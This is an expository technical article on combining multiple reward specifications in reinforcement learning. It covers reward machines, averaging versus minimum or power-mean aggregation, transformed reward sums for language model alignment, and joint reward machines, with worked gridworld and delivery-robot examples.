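# Combining several reward specifications into one objective: lost task signals, conflicting rewards and guaranteed minimum performance

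## Rewards, reward machines and what an average of them means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries something and receives a number, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Someone has to write the rule that produces the numbers. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an artificial agent has no inborn sense of reward, so even a robot in a real building depends on a reward function that a person programmed. A reward specification is any such rule, whether a formula, a program, a learned scorer or a finite-state machine. Many agents have several of them at once, and the usual way to combine them into a single objective is to add or average them.

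### States, actions and value

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In a small office laid out as a grid, the state is the agent's position, the actions are up, down, left and right, and the transition function moves the agent one cell unless a wall blocks it. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

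A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth action is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher on this measure.

### A machine that pays for coffee

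Many ordinary tasks break the Markov assumption. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces one of them, the coffee task, step by step. The agent moves on a 12 by 9 grid and earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. Reaching the office earns the reward only if the agent has already been to the coffee machine, and the agent's position does not record whether it has.

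A reward machine supplies the missing memory. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, it has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, in which the machine stops.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the events of the latest step, and gives the next machine state.
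- δᵣ is the reward output. It takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The events come from a fixed list P, here "at the coffee machine" and "at the office". A labelling function maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that occurred during that step. In the general form of the machine, δᵣ gives a whole reward function for each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot's joints applied.

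The coffee machine (the automaton, that is) needs only u₀ for "no coffee yet", u₁ for "has coffee" and a terminal state f. The event "at the coffee machine" takes it from u₀ to u₁, and "at the office" takes it from u₁ to f with a payment of 1. Every other combination leaves the state alone and pays nothing. The example run of Parac and colleagues starts one cell to the right of the coffee:

| Action | Position afterwards | Event | Machine state | Reward |
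|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ → f | 1 |

The agent stands on cell (4, 6) twice and should go left the first time and down the second. A policy that sees only the position cannot tell the two visits apart. Always going left there sends the agent back and forth between that cell and the coffee forever, while always going down takes it to the office without coffee. Suppose the episode ends when the agent enters the office, with or without coffee. An agent that chooses between left and down on that cell with a fair coin then succeeds in half of its episodes, some of them after wasted trips, and its value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.31. An agent that sees the machine's state gets 0.729.

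So the policy has to take both states as input, π(a | s, u). Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and the machine together form an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (s, u). Any standard learning algorithm therefore applies, and one that finds an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also finds one here.

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, measured what happens without that input. They trained a single agent on up to ten gridworld tasks at once, each with its own reward machine. One version of the agent received the machines' rewards, another received a description of the current machine state (an instruction in words, encoded as a vector), and a third received both. The version with only rewards learned several tasks but struggled because its input didn't show which sub-goal was active. The version with only descriptions performed much worse as the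 number of tasks grew. Only the version with both kept a high success rate at ten tasks. Each curve averages three training runs, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact gaps.

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Adding states lets it distinguish histories that a regular expression can distinguish, which covers sequences, loops and sub-tasks in either order. Because its memory is finite, it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has been somewhere. The machine also depends on correct labels. A robot that recognises events through a camera will sometimes be wrong, and one false "coffee" label puts the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) therefore gives the policy a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state, instead of a single state.

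### How one agent comes to have several specifications

The simplest reason for having several reward specifications is having several tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave one agent four tasks in the office: deliver coffee, deliver mail, patrol four marked locations, and deliver both coffee and mail, all without stepping on the decorations. Their agent worked on one task per episode and switched to the next when the episode ended. Each task had its own reward machine, so the machine's state also identified the current task. Specifications need to be combined when several of them score the same stretch of behaviour. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) treats such a case, in which an MDP is coupled with several reward machines and each step has one overall reward.

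Sometimes the specifications belong to different parties. In federated reinforcement learning, several clients train one common policy by sending updates to a central server, while each client keeps its raw data. The clients may have different goals. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, give each client its own reward function and use the average of the clients' values as the objective. A single party can also have competing goals. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention balancing effectiveness against side effects in medical treatment, and speed against safety and energy use in robotics. Two tasks conflict when behaviour that raises the value of one lowers the value of the other.

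Reward specifications can also come from rules about how to do a task. The programmer can build such a rule into the task's own reward machine, as in the office example, where breaking a decoration ends the episode without reward, or add it as a separate reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues did the latter with a simulated cheetah-like robot, which received a reward of 1000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step for applying force to its joints. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly trains a language model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer, one for keeping to the required format and one for length.

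Reward machines used to be few because people had to write them by hand, but language models now do much of that work. Parac and Ardon give a language model a set of task descriptions. The model proposes one list of events for all the tasks, then uses those events to write a reward machine for each task. Creus Castanver and colleagues had open models of various sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks in a family of gridworlds. It is now easy to produce many specifications without having considered how to combine them.

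### Averaging the rewards and averaging the values

With n specifications, a policy has a vector of n values (V₁, …, Vₙ). Two vectors cannot always be ranked. A policy with values (0.6, 0.5) is better than one with (0.6, 0.4), but neither better nor worse than one with (0.9, 0.1). A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy is better on one task and at least as good on all the rest. There are usually many such policies, and to choose among them someone has to supply what Aronis and colleagues call a utility function, a rule that turns the vector into a single number.

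The mean is the simplest rule of that kind. The natural way to judge it is to compare the combined policy with each task's specialist policy, which is the best policy for that task alone. The combined policy's shortfall on a task is the specialist's value on that task minus the combined policy's value on it.

There are two places at which to take the mean. One can run the policy, work out its n values and average those. Or one can average the rewards at every step, pay the agent r̄ = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, and work out one value from that stream of payments. If all the tasks share the same dynamics, the two procedures give the same number for every policy:

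(1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ · (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ] = V̄(π)

Here rᵢ,ₜ is the reward from specification i at step t, and V̄ is the value under the averaged reward. The first and last steps apply definitions. The middle step moves the average inside the expectation, which is valid because all n expectations are over the same random trajectories, generated by one agent following one policy in one environment. Labbi and colleagues prove this as a lemma for clients that differ only in their rewards. The same derivation works for a weighted sum, as long as the weights are fixed and every task uses the same discount.

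For example, if a coffee specification gives a reward of 1 on the fourth action of a run and a mail specification gives a reward of 1 on the eighth, their values with γ = 0.9 are 0.729 and about 0.478, and the mean is about 0.604. The averaged reward is one half on each of those actions, so its value is 0.3645 plus about 0.239, which is also about 0.604.

The argument still holds for reward machines. All the machines follow the same events, and the rewards become Markovian once the state includes the position of every machine along with that of the agent (automata theorists call the joint machine a product). The lemma then implies that some deterministic policy on that enlarged state attains the best possible average, so the agent doesn't need to randomize or keep any further memory.

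Maximizing average performance is therefore the same objective as maximizing the averaged reward. If the optimal policy under the averaged reward neglects one of the tasks, that policy still has the best average performance, so averaging the rewards has not distorted the objective. This equivalence does not determine how easily a learning algorithm will find the policy.

The condition about shared dynamics matters. Labbi and colleagues construct two clients who start in the same state with the same two actions. For one client, the first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 10 at every step from then on, and the second action leaves it in the start state. For the other client, the actions are swapped. Any deterministic policy gets only one client to the rewarding state, so the average value is 45 at γ = 0.9. A policy that picks between the actions with equal probability eventually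 gets both clients there, and the proof puts its average value at 54 or more. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so averaging the two reward functions cannot reduce this problem to one. A single robot in one building meets the condition, but a fleet of robots that share a policy across different buildings may not.

### A robot with three deliveries

A robot has three delivery jobs to do in one shift. Each job has a reward machine like the one for coffee. The machine stays in its initial state until the robot picks up a particular parcel, gives a reward of 1 when the robot hands it over, and gives no reward after that. Finishing one job does not end the shift. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so the robot's value on a job is the probability that it completes the job before the shift ends.

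The robot has four available plans. Three are specialists that each always complete one job and never get to the other two, so their value vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The fourth is a shared plan that divides the shift among the jobs and completes each with probability q, so its value vector is (q, q, q). The size of q depends on the building, the distances and how much the robot loses by switching between jobs.

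For any q strictly between 0 and 1, all four plans are Pareto-optimal among themselves, since each specialist beats the shared plan on one job and loses to it on two. The averaged reward ranks them, and which plan comes first depends on q. However, the vector (q, q, q) does not show how often the three deliveries succeed on the same shift. With q = ½, the robot might deliver all three parcels on half of its shifts and none on the others, or its three deliveries might succeed independently of one another. Both cases have the same values and the same average, but in the second, all three parcels arrive on only one shift in eight.

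## Deciding whether the combination means all, any or a trade between tasks

Averaging rewards suits only some purposes. Before choosing a formula, a designer has to decide whether one behaviour must serve every task at once. Suppose a dispatcher tells the robot with three deliveries which parcel matters on each shift. The robot can then follow the specialist plan for that parcel, and its shortfall on that job is zero. The tasks compete only if nobody names a parcel or if all three parcels have to arrive on the same shift.

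### One policy for each task

An agent that can observe its current task can use a task-conditioned policy. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) writes this policy as π(a | s, k), where k is the task, so the agent can act differently in the same state depending on the task. The office agent of Toro Icarte and colleagues had such a policy, because the state of its reward machine also identified the task.

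Conditioning removes the conflict from the behaviour, but some can remain in training. If one neural network holds the policies for all the tasks, each training step changes its parameters along the sum of the tasks' gradients, where a task's gradient is the direction of change that improves it fastest. When two gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves one task makes the other worse. Training a separate network for each task avoids this, but the tasks then share no parameters.

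In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) prove that learning a separate policy for each reward mostly doesn't require separate data. Their learner knows M reward functions but not the environment's transition probabilities, and must return a policy for every reward whose value is within ε of the best. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, learning a single reward takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, and learning M rewards one after another takes M times as many. Their algorithm takes about SAH³ log M/ε², up to further logarithmic factors. Going from two rewards to a thousand multiplies the number of episodes for separate learning by 500 and the log M factor by about 10.

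The saving is possible because an episode run for one reward also records how the environment responds to actions, which is useful for all the others. The algorithm keeps one shared estimate of the transitions. In each episode it draws a reward at random and runs the policy that looks best for that reward under optimistic assumptions. It then uses fresh episodes to make a cautious estimate for every reward, and draws a reward more often if its optimistic and cautious estimates are still far apart. Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound that grows with log M until M is exponential in the number of states, so no algorithm can do much better.

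Woo, Joshi and Chi (2026), in *Exploration via Exploitation*, study many agents at once, such as cars in one city with different destinations. A server pools the agents' transition counts, while each agent computes its own values and chooses what to explore. The number of episodes each agent needs to reach a given average regret (the value it loses while learning) falls in proportion to the number of agents, however much their rewards differ. Woo and colleagues contrast this with a single consensus policy trained on the average value, which can be far from every agent's optimum.

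They also tried agents that never explore deliberately and rely on their different goals to spread them over the environment. In random test environments, this failed with one or four agents. With 16 or 64 agents, it did about as well as the version with deliberate exploration, and with 128 it did better.

Both theorems assume a finite set of states, known rewards and the same dynamics for every task. Reward machines increase the number of states, S, and the bounds grow with S. Three delivery machines with three states each can multiply S by up to 27.

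### The same plans under different rules

Often one behaviour has to satisfy every specification. For example, a language model's single answer has to be both correct and in the required format. If the designer wants every task done, the usual rule is the minimum or a logical AND. If any one task is enough, it is the maximum or an OR. If the designer would accept less of one task for more of another, it is a weighted sum. The specifications may also be several imperfect readings of a single goal, in which case the designer needs a way of combining evidence.

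The table shows how much the choice matters for the delivery robot's shared plan at q = ½, both when the deliveries are all-or-none and when they are independent.

| Measure | Specialist | Shared plan, all or none | Shared plan, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three values | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Highest value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that all three arrive on one shift | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
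| Chance that at least one arrives | 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, distinguish two ways of applying a rule such as the minimum. The first averages each task's return over many runs and then applies the rule, which gives the scalarised expected return. The second applies the rule to each run and then averages the results, which gives the expected scalarised return. For independent deliveries scored by the minimum, the first method gives ½ and the second gives ⅛. The first suits a courier with monthly targets for each customer, while the second suits a surgeon waiting for a complete set of instruments. A weighted sum gives the same number either way, so a designer who averages rewards doesn't have to choose between the two methods.

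El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, put the minimum, the mean and the maximum on one scale with the power mean:

μₚ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary mean. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, and as p rises it approaches the maximum. For two tasks with values 0.9 and 0.1, the power mean is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.3 in the limit p = 0 and 0.18 at p = −1. A balanced pair, 0.5 and 0.5, scores 0.5 at every p, so it scores higher than the lopsided pair when p is below 1, the same at p = 1 and lower when p is above 1. These comparisons only make sense if the values share a scale, so El Mabsout and colleagues first convert each value to a number between 0 and 1. They also apply the power mean to long-run values instead of step-by-step rewards, which lets an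 agent neglect one task for a while if that helps both in the end.

They report that a plain average of competing tasks can behave like "any". In their example the agent puts efforts b₁ and b₂, each between 0 and 1, into two tasks that interfere with each other:

f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₂) and f₂ = b₂(1 − αb₁)

The mean of f₁ and f₂ is (b₁ + b₂)/2 − αb₁b₂. Full effort on both tasks scores 1 − α, full effort on one scores ½, and the larger of these is the highest possible mean. At α = 0.8, maximising the mean gives task values of 1 and 0, while maximising the minimum gives about 0.31 for each. When α is below ½, full effort on both tasks maximises the mean, so the mean acts as an OR only if the tasks interfere strongly enough.

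### Requiring every task

Adding separate rewards together does not make any one of them a requirement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from training a language model that calls tools. The reward was a score for correctness plus a weighted bonus for grounding the answer, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. It produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone. But because each part is scored independently, the model gets the grounding bonus even when its answer is wrong.

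Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a sum that does mean "all". They start from reward models, which are scorers trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The difference between two answers' rewards, passed through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), estimates the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Wang and colleagues pick a reference answer for each property, such as helpfulness, and call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference. They then train on

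u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ)

Each term is the log of the probability that the answer is good on property i. Adding logs multiplies probabilities, so u is the log of the probability that the answer is good on every property.

Suppose one answer is good with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards, measured from the references, are 2.2 and 2.2 for the first answer and −0.2 and 4.6 for the second. Both sums are 4.4, so training on the raw sum does not favour the first, more balanced answer. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, and training on the transformed sum raises the odds of the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

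Multiplying treats the judgements as independent for a given prompt and answer. The separate reward models contain no information about how the properties interact. If one flaw, such as an invented source, makes an answer both false and unhelpful, the product counts that flaw twice. The choice of reference answer also matters, because the transformed reward rises steadily up to the reference and then quickly flattens. Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the reward over 64 sampled answers for helpfulness.

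They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum gave a larger joint improvement than the raw sum at every strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With the raw sum, the model usually lost on one of the two properties. Other language models judged the responses, so the evidence about what people would prefer is indirect.

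### Accepting any route to the goal

In a crafting game called CraftWorld, an agent can build a bridge in two ways. It can gather wood and iron, in either order, and use a factory, or it can gather wood and grass and use a toolshed. Suppose someone writes one reward machine for each method, with a reward of 1 on completion, and averages the two. The first bridge earns one half. Building a second bridge by the other method earns another half, so the agent has a reason to build a bridge that nobody needs. If any one bridge is enough, the combined machine should give the reward only once.

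Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, generate such a machine automatically:

1. Someone describes the task as a list of facts, such as "has wood" and "has bridge", and a list of abstract actions, with the facts that each action requires and changes.
2. A search works backwards from the goal. For each unmet requirement it tries every action that would supply it, and it adds an ordering constraint wherever one action would undo what another needs. The results are partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where the order matters. The search collects all of them. The bridge task has two, which together cover four fixed sequences.
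3. The machine gets a state for every partial history that fits one of these plans, and a final state for the goal. Progress on any plan moves it forward, and events that fit no plan leave it where it is. It pays −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, so shorter routes have higher value.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the machine for all plans is at least as good, from every starting state, as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. An agent can do anything with the machine for all plans that it could learn to do with one plan's machine, so the wider choice can't lower the optimum. By the same argument, a machine built from one partial-order plan is at least as good as a machine built from one fixed sequence.

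That guarantee is relative to the plans in the description. For the best policy under the machine to also be the best policy for the original task of reaching the goal in the fewest actions, the description must be "adequate". This means that the goal consists of facts on the list, and that some quickest policy passes through all the events of at least one plan in an order the plan allows. If the list leaves out grass, the search never finds the rope bridge, and an agent that starts beside a meadow may walk a long way for iron.

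The experiments used ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each of three tasks (bridge, gold, and gold-or-gem), and every agent trained for 10 million steps. On all three tasks, the agent with the maximally permissive machine earned higher final rewards than the pooled agents with single-plan machines. The pool mixes good plans with bad ones, so the comparison measures the gain over picking a plan blindly, not over picking the best one. On one gold-or-gem map, the agent restricted to the gem finished in 60 steps, the same number as the agent with the maximally permissive machine. The agent that had to fetch gold over a rope bridge took 63 steps, and the one that had to use an iron bridge never finished.

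The drawback of this freedom is that agents with the full machine learned more slowly on every task, most noticeably on gold-or-gem. The number of plans also grows exponentially with the number of abstract actions in the worst case.

### Trading one task against another

A weighted sum is the right rule when there is a real rate of exchange between the tasks. If a courier firm loses £4 for each undelivered parcel and £1 for each kilometre driven, the weights are 4 and 1, and it is correct to leave behind a parcel that would take 5 extra kilometres to deliver. Without such a rate, the weights are guesses about what will produce the desired compromise, and it is possible that no weights will produce it.

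Suppose a robot can water one of two gardens completely or 40 per cent of each, so its options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). In a weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always scores 0.4, while the better of the two one-garden options scores at least 0.5. Vamplew and colleagues warn that sometimes no weighting will select the best compromise, as happens here. How much that matters depends on whether the designer cares about averages or single runs. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose a garden averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both tasks, but each day one garden gets no water. Where the designer's preferences may change, Vamplew and colleagues recommend learning many policies for different trade-offs and letting a person choose among them, although this takes more computation.

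Some designers want certain tasks to take priority over others instead of being traded against them, but it is easy to get that priority wrong when writing it as a single number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to generate scientific ideas and scores each idea on five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the primary total, so that secondary items don't dilute the signal. Otherwise its reward is the total of all nine, which gives the model more feedback early in training. But if each item scores 0 or 1, the formula as printed gives 7 to an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items, and only 5 to a better idea that meets all nine.

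Some ways of combining tasks cannot be expressed as a single Markovian reward, however careful the formula. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) treat a multi-objective task as a complete ranking of all policies. They prove that if one scalar Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, with the same states, actions and discount, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single reward therefore cannot express a ranking that no weighted sum reproduces. Except in degenerate cases, such rankings include strict priority, ranking by the worst task's value, ranking by the number of tasks that reach a threshold, and maximizing one reward subject to a threshold on another. A worst-task ranking is degenerate, for example, if the same task always scores lowest, because only that task then affects the ranking.

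A single reward can't always reproduce a ranking of policies by their worst task. For example, policy A has values (1, 0) on two tasks, policy B has (0, 1), and policy C chooses between A and B with a fair coin. C ranks first by worst task, with ½ against 0 for both A and B. Under any single reward, C's value is the average of A's and B's, so C can't beat both.

The theorem for rankings of expected values still applies when reward-machine states are added, because the enlarged environment is also an MDP. The added states do help when "all" means completing every task in the same shift. A machine that records which parcels have arrived can give a reward of 1 when the third arrives, and the expected value of that reward is the probability that all three arrive in one shift.

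The result would be much weaker if a task meant one desired policy instead of a ranking of policies, because every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a ranking because learning algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Algorithms that keep the tasks' values separate, including some that maximize the lowest value, can optimize objectives that no single reward can express.

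### Several readings of one hidden goal

Alice says that she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. A reward model trained on what she says gives toast a high reward, and one trained on what she does gives cake a high reward. These two specifications may reflect only one true preference, and a robot that serves half portions of each may not satisfy her. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) use this example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* to introduce the problem of combining two learned rewards that conflict.

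If each reward were the truth plus independent Gaussian noise, the average would be a sensible best guess. Statisticians would normally use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the likelihoods of the two readings. In Alice's case, however, at least one reading is confidently wrong, because the method behind it makes a false assumption about her. Every candidate for her true reward then has a very low likelihood under one reading or the other, and the result after normalization can be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a broad distribution over possible rewards instead. They treat a reward as a list of weights on features of the state, such as the number of cakes, and set out four desiderata:

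- The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one reading or the other, in case different features are wrong in different readings.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. Alice can fly for $1 in 9 hours, $2 in 5, $6 in 2 or $9 in 1. One reading puts nine times as much weight on time as on money, and the other does the reverse. The average weights them equally and books the five-hour flight. A good distribution would make each of the four flights a live possibility, so that the assistant asks her.
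- Where both readings lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version this applies to each feature separately.
- The behaviours that the two readings recommend should be about equally likely.

Adding the rewards fails the strong version of the third criterion. In one example, an agent that maximizes either reward alone ends in a state with a certain feature, but an agent that maximizes their sum ends in a state without it.

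The paper's own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It draws a random proportion b and simulates a set of runs, with a share b from an agent that maximizes the first reward and the rest from an agent that maximizes the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find one reward that accounts for the whole set. Repeating this gives the distribution over rewards. Every reward in the distribution leads to a blend of the two original behaviours, so the blend's true return is never below that of the worse original. MIRD meets the fourth desideratum and the strong version of the third, but neither of the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from all the feature-by-feature mixtures of the readings. It meets the first, second and fourth, but only a weak version of the third.

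An agent that maximizes expected reward and will never learn more gains nothing from a distribution over reward weights, because its expected reward is the reward at the mean weights. The distribution matters if the agent can ask questions or delay irreversible steps. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only the delaying of irreversible steps, in a gridworld kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. The agent avoided actions that would prevent it from satisfying rewards it still considered possible.

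In one test, one reward valued only cake and the other only toast, with toast weighted more heavily. The right behaviour was to make dough and stop. When the two rewards were summed, the agent made toast every time, because a single reward left it with no uncertainty about what to pursue. Of the seven methods tested, MIRD and MIRD-IF let the toast reward override the cake reward least often, although the agent sometimes did nothing because the inferred rewards put a negative weight on dough.

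In another test, both readings also gave pasta a small reward. The agent kept its flour under MIRD-IF and three simpler methods, but under MIRD it made dough and could no longer make pasta. Keeping the flour is right if each reading may be wrong about which dish to reward most. If the readings can be trusted where they agree, the agent should make dough, since neither reading would lead it to make pasta. No method can be right in both cases. These results come from five random seeds in one small kitchen with known dynamics. Each sample from the MIRD distribution requires a separate run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect could take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments.

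## Building one reward machine from several

An agent that works under several reward machines must track its progress in each. The usual solution is to run the machines in parallel and treat their combined states as the state of one larger machine. Aronis and colleagues define this larger machine for tasks whose rewards stay separate, and test it in a small environment called ButtonWorld.

ButtonWorld is a 5 by 5 grid with two buttons. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Button A is three cells right and one up from the start, and button B is one right and three up. The agent presses a button by stepping onto its cell, so to press the same button twice in a row it has to step off and back on. One task rewards the sequence abb (A, then B, then B again) and the other rewards baa.

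### Running the machines side by side

The machine for abb waits in state 0 for A, in state 1 for B and in state 2 for a second B, which earns the reward. Pressing A in state 2 sends it back to state 1. The machine for baa is the same with the buttons swapped. To join them:

1. Make a joint state from one state of each machine. Here the start is (0, 0).
2. After every step, give each machine the events that appear on its own list, and let it move by its own transition function.
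3. Collect the machines' rewards in a vector.
4. Decide which joint states end the run.

If the agent presses A, B and B, the joint state goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), and the third press gives a reward of (1, 0). The first press of B advances both machines because it is the second letter of abb and the first of baa.

None of these steps adds the rewards together. A designer who wants an average computes it after step 3, as *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* does with a weighted sum. In that paper, the policy receives the environment's state and the state of every machine. The designer can later change the weights, or pass the reward vector to an algorithm that handles several objectives, without rebuilding the machine.

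*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also averages rewards, but across the parts of one formula. When the formula requires two conditions together, its automaton splits into copies, and the agent receives the average of their rewards. An agent that maximizes the return in every copy also maximizes the average. If the copies conflict, though, maximizing the average can again mean satisfying only one condition, even though the formula requires both.

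### What the policy has to see

Suppose each task gives its reward once and the run then continues. The agent can complete both tasks by pressing abbaa. It needs 4 steps to reach A, 4 to reach B, 2 to press B again, 4 to return to A and 2 to press A again, so the rewards arrive on the 10th and 16th actions. With a reward of 1 for each task and γ = 0.99, the values are 0.914 and 0.860.

A deterministic policy that depends only on the agent's cell gets stuck in a loop, as in the coffee task. To press B twice in a row, the agent has to leave B and come back without touching A, and it then repeats those moves forever. It completes abb but never baa, and the average value drops from 0.887 to 0.457.

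Randomizing recovers much of the loss. If the agent tosses a fair coin one cell after leaving a button to decide whether to turn back or go on to the other button, its values are about 0.818 and 0.770. Wasted trips reduce these values only slightly at γ = 0.99, but would reduce them more under a stronger discount.

Giving the policy the state of only one of the two machines is not enough either. A deterministic policy that observes only the abb machine can learn abbaa but not baabb. In baabb the agent presses A twice, and the abb machine is in state 1 after both presses. The agent has to turn back after the first press and leave for B after the second, but its cell and the machine state are the same both times.

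*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) extends the idea to agents with incomplete observations and treats the observation and an error-free machine state together as Markovian. This works only if the machine state supplies all the relevant information missing from the observation.

### Counting the joint states and removing some

Two machines with four states each have up to 16 joint states, and five have up to 1,024. On a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a table with one entry for each combination of cell, joint state and action grows from 1,600 entries with two machines to 102,400 with five.

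Many joint states may be impossible to reach, so Aronis and colleagues build the joint machine outwards from its starting state and add a new state only when some set of events leads to it. Before either ButtonWorld task is complete, each machine has three possible states, which makes nine pairs. Only five can occur: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The pair (1, 1), for example, cannot occur because the latest press would have to be both A and B.

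A designer can also merge equivalent states, meaning states where any given sequence of future events earns the same rewards from each of them. If the separate machines contain no equivalent states, neither does the joint machine with vector rewards, so the designer only needs to merge states within each machine before combining the machines.

Removing unreachable states helps in ButtonWorld because both tasks use the same buttons. The robot with three deliveries has a different pair of events for each job, so all 27 joint states can occur if it can carry several parcels at once. In that worst case, the work of building the machine grows in proportion to the number of joint states times the number of possible event sets. For five four-state machines with ten events between them, that is about a million combinations.

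### Jobs that can be done in any order

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a robot fetches boxes one at a time and takes each to a station. A reward machine that spells out every order has 7 states before the goal for two boxes and 178,881 for eight.

Their agenda machine labels each state with its distance from the start, the set of remaining subtasks and the current objective, then merges states with identical labels. This leaves 6 states for two boxes and 510 for eight. The joint machine of Aronis and colleagues already saves some states in the same way, because each joint state records which tasks are finished but not which one finished first.

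A coupled machine goes further by splitting a state with several remaining subtasks into one state per subtask. The agent occupies all of these states at once, so one step in the environment can train the policies for all the remaining subtasks. The agent needs one movement policy for each box and one for the station, so eight boxes require nine policies. To choose the order of subtasks, it stores the fewest steps to the goal it has observed from each split state and heads for the subtask with the lowest number. In a two-box example, the numbers are 12 for box 1 and 10 for box 2, so it fetches box 2 first. The number of split states still grows exponentially, but each needs only one stored number instead of a separate policy.

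Reusing one policy per subtask works poorly when the best way to do a subtask depends on the next one. In an environment called Water, the agent steers a ball into other moving balls, and it may need to slow down before one contact to be in position for the next. Levina and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for a subtask when the whole episode took longer than the shortest one so far. Without this adjustment, the agent converged to worse policies.

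In tests with up to eight boxes, six offices or five balls, the coupled method learned faster than the standard reward-machine methods. The machines that spelled out every order ran out of memory above five boxes. Levina and colleagues claim convergence to an optimal solution only for deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, one lucky run can make the recorded minimum number of steps too low. The method's only goal is to finish every task, so it offers no choice of trade-offs between tasks.

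### Which machine ends the run

Aronis and colleagues end the run as soon as any machine reaches a terminal state. With the coffee machine and a similar mail machine, the first delivery ends the run. The stopping rule alone therefore prevents the robot from ever earning both rewards, even if the two offices are next door to each other.

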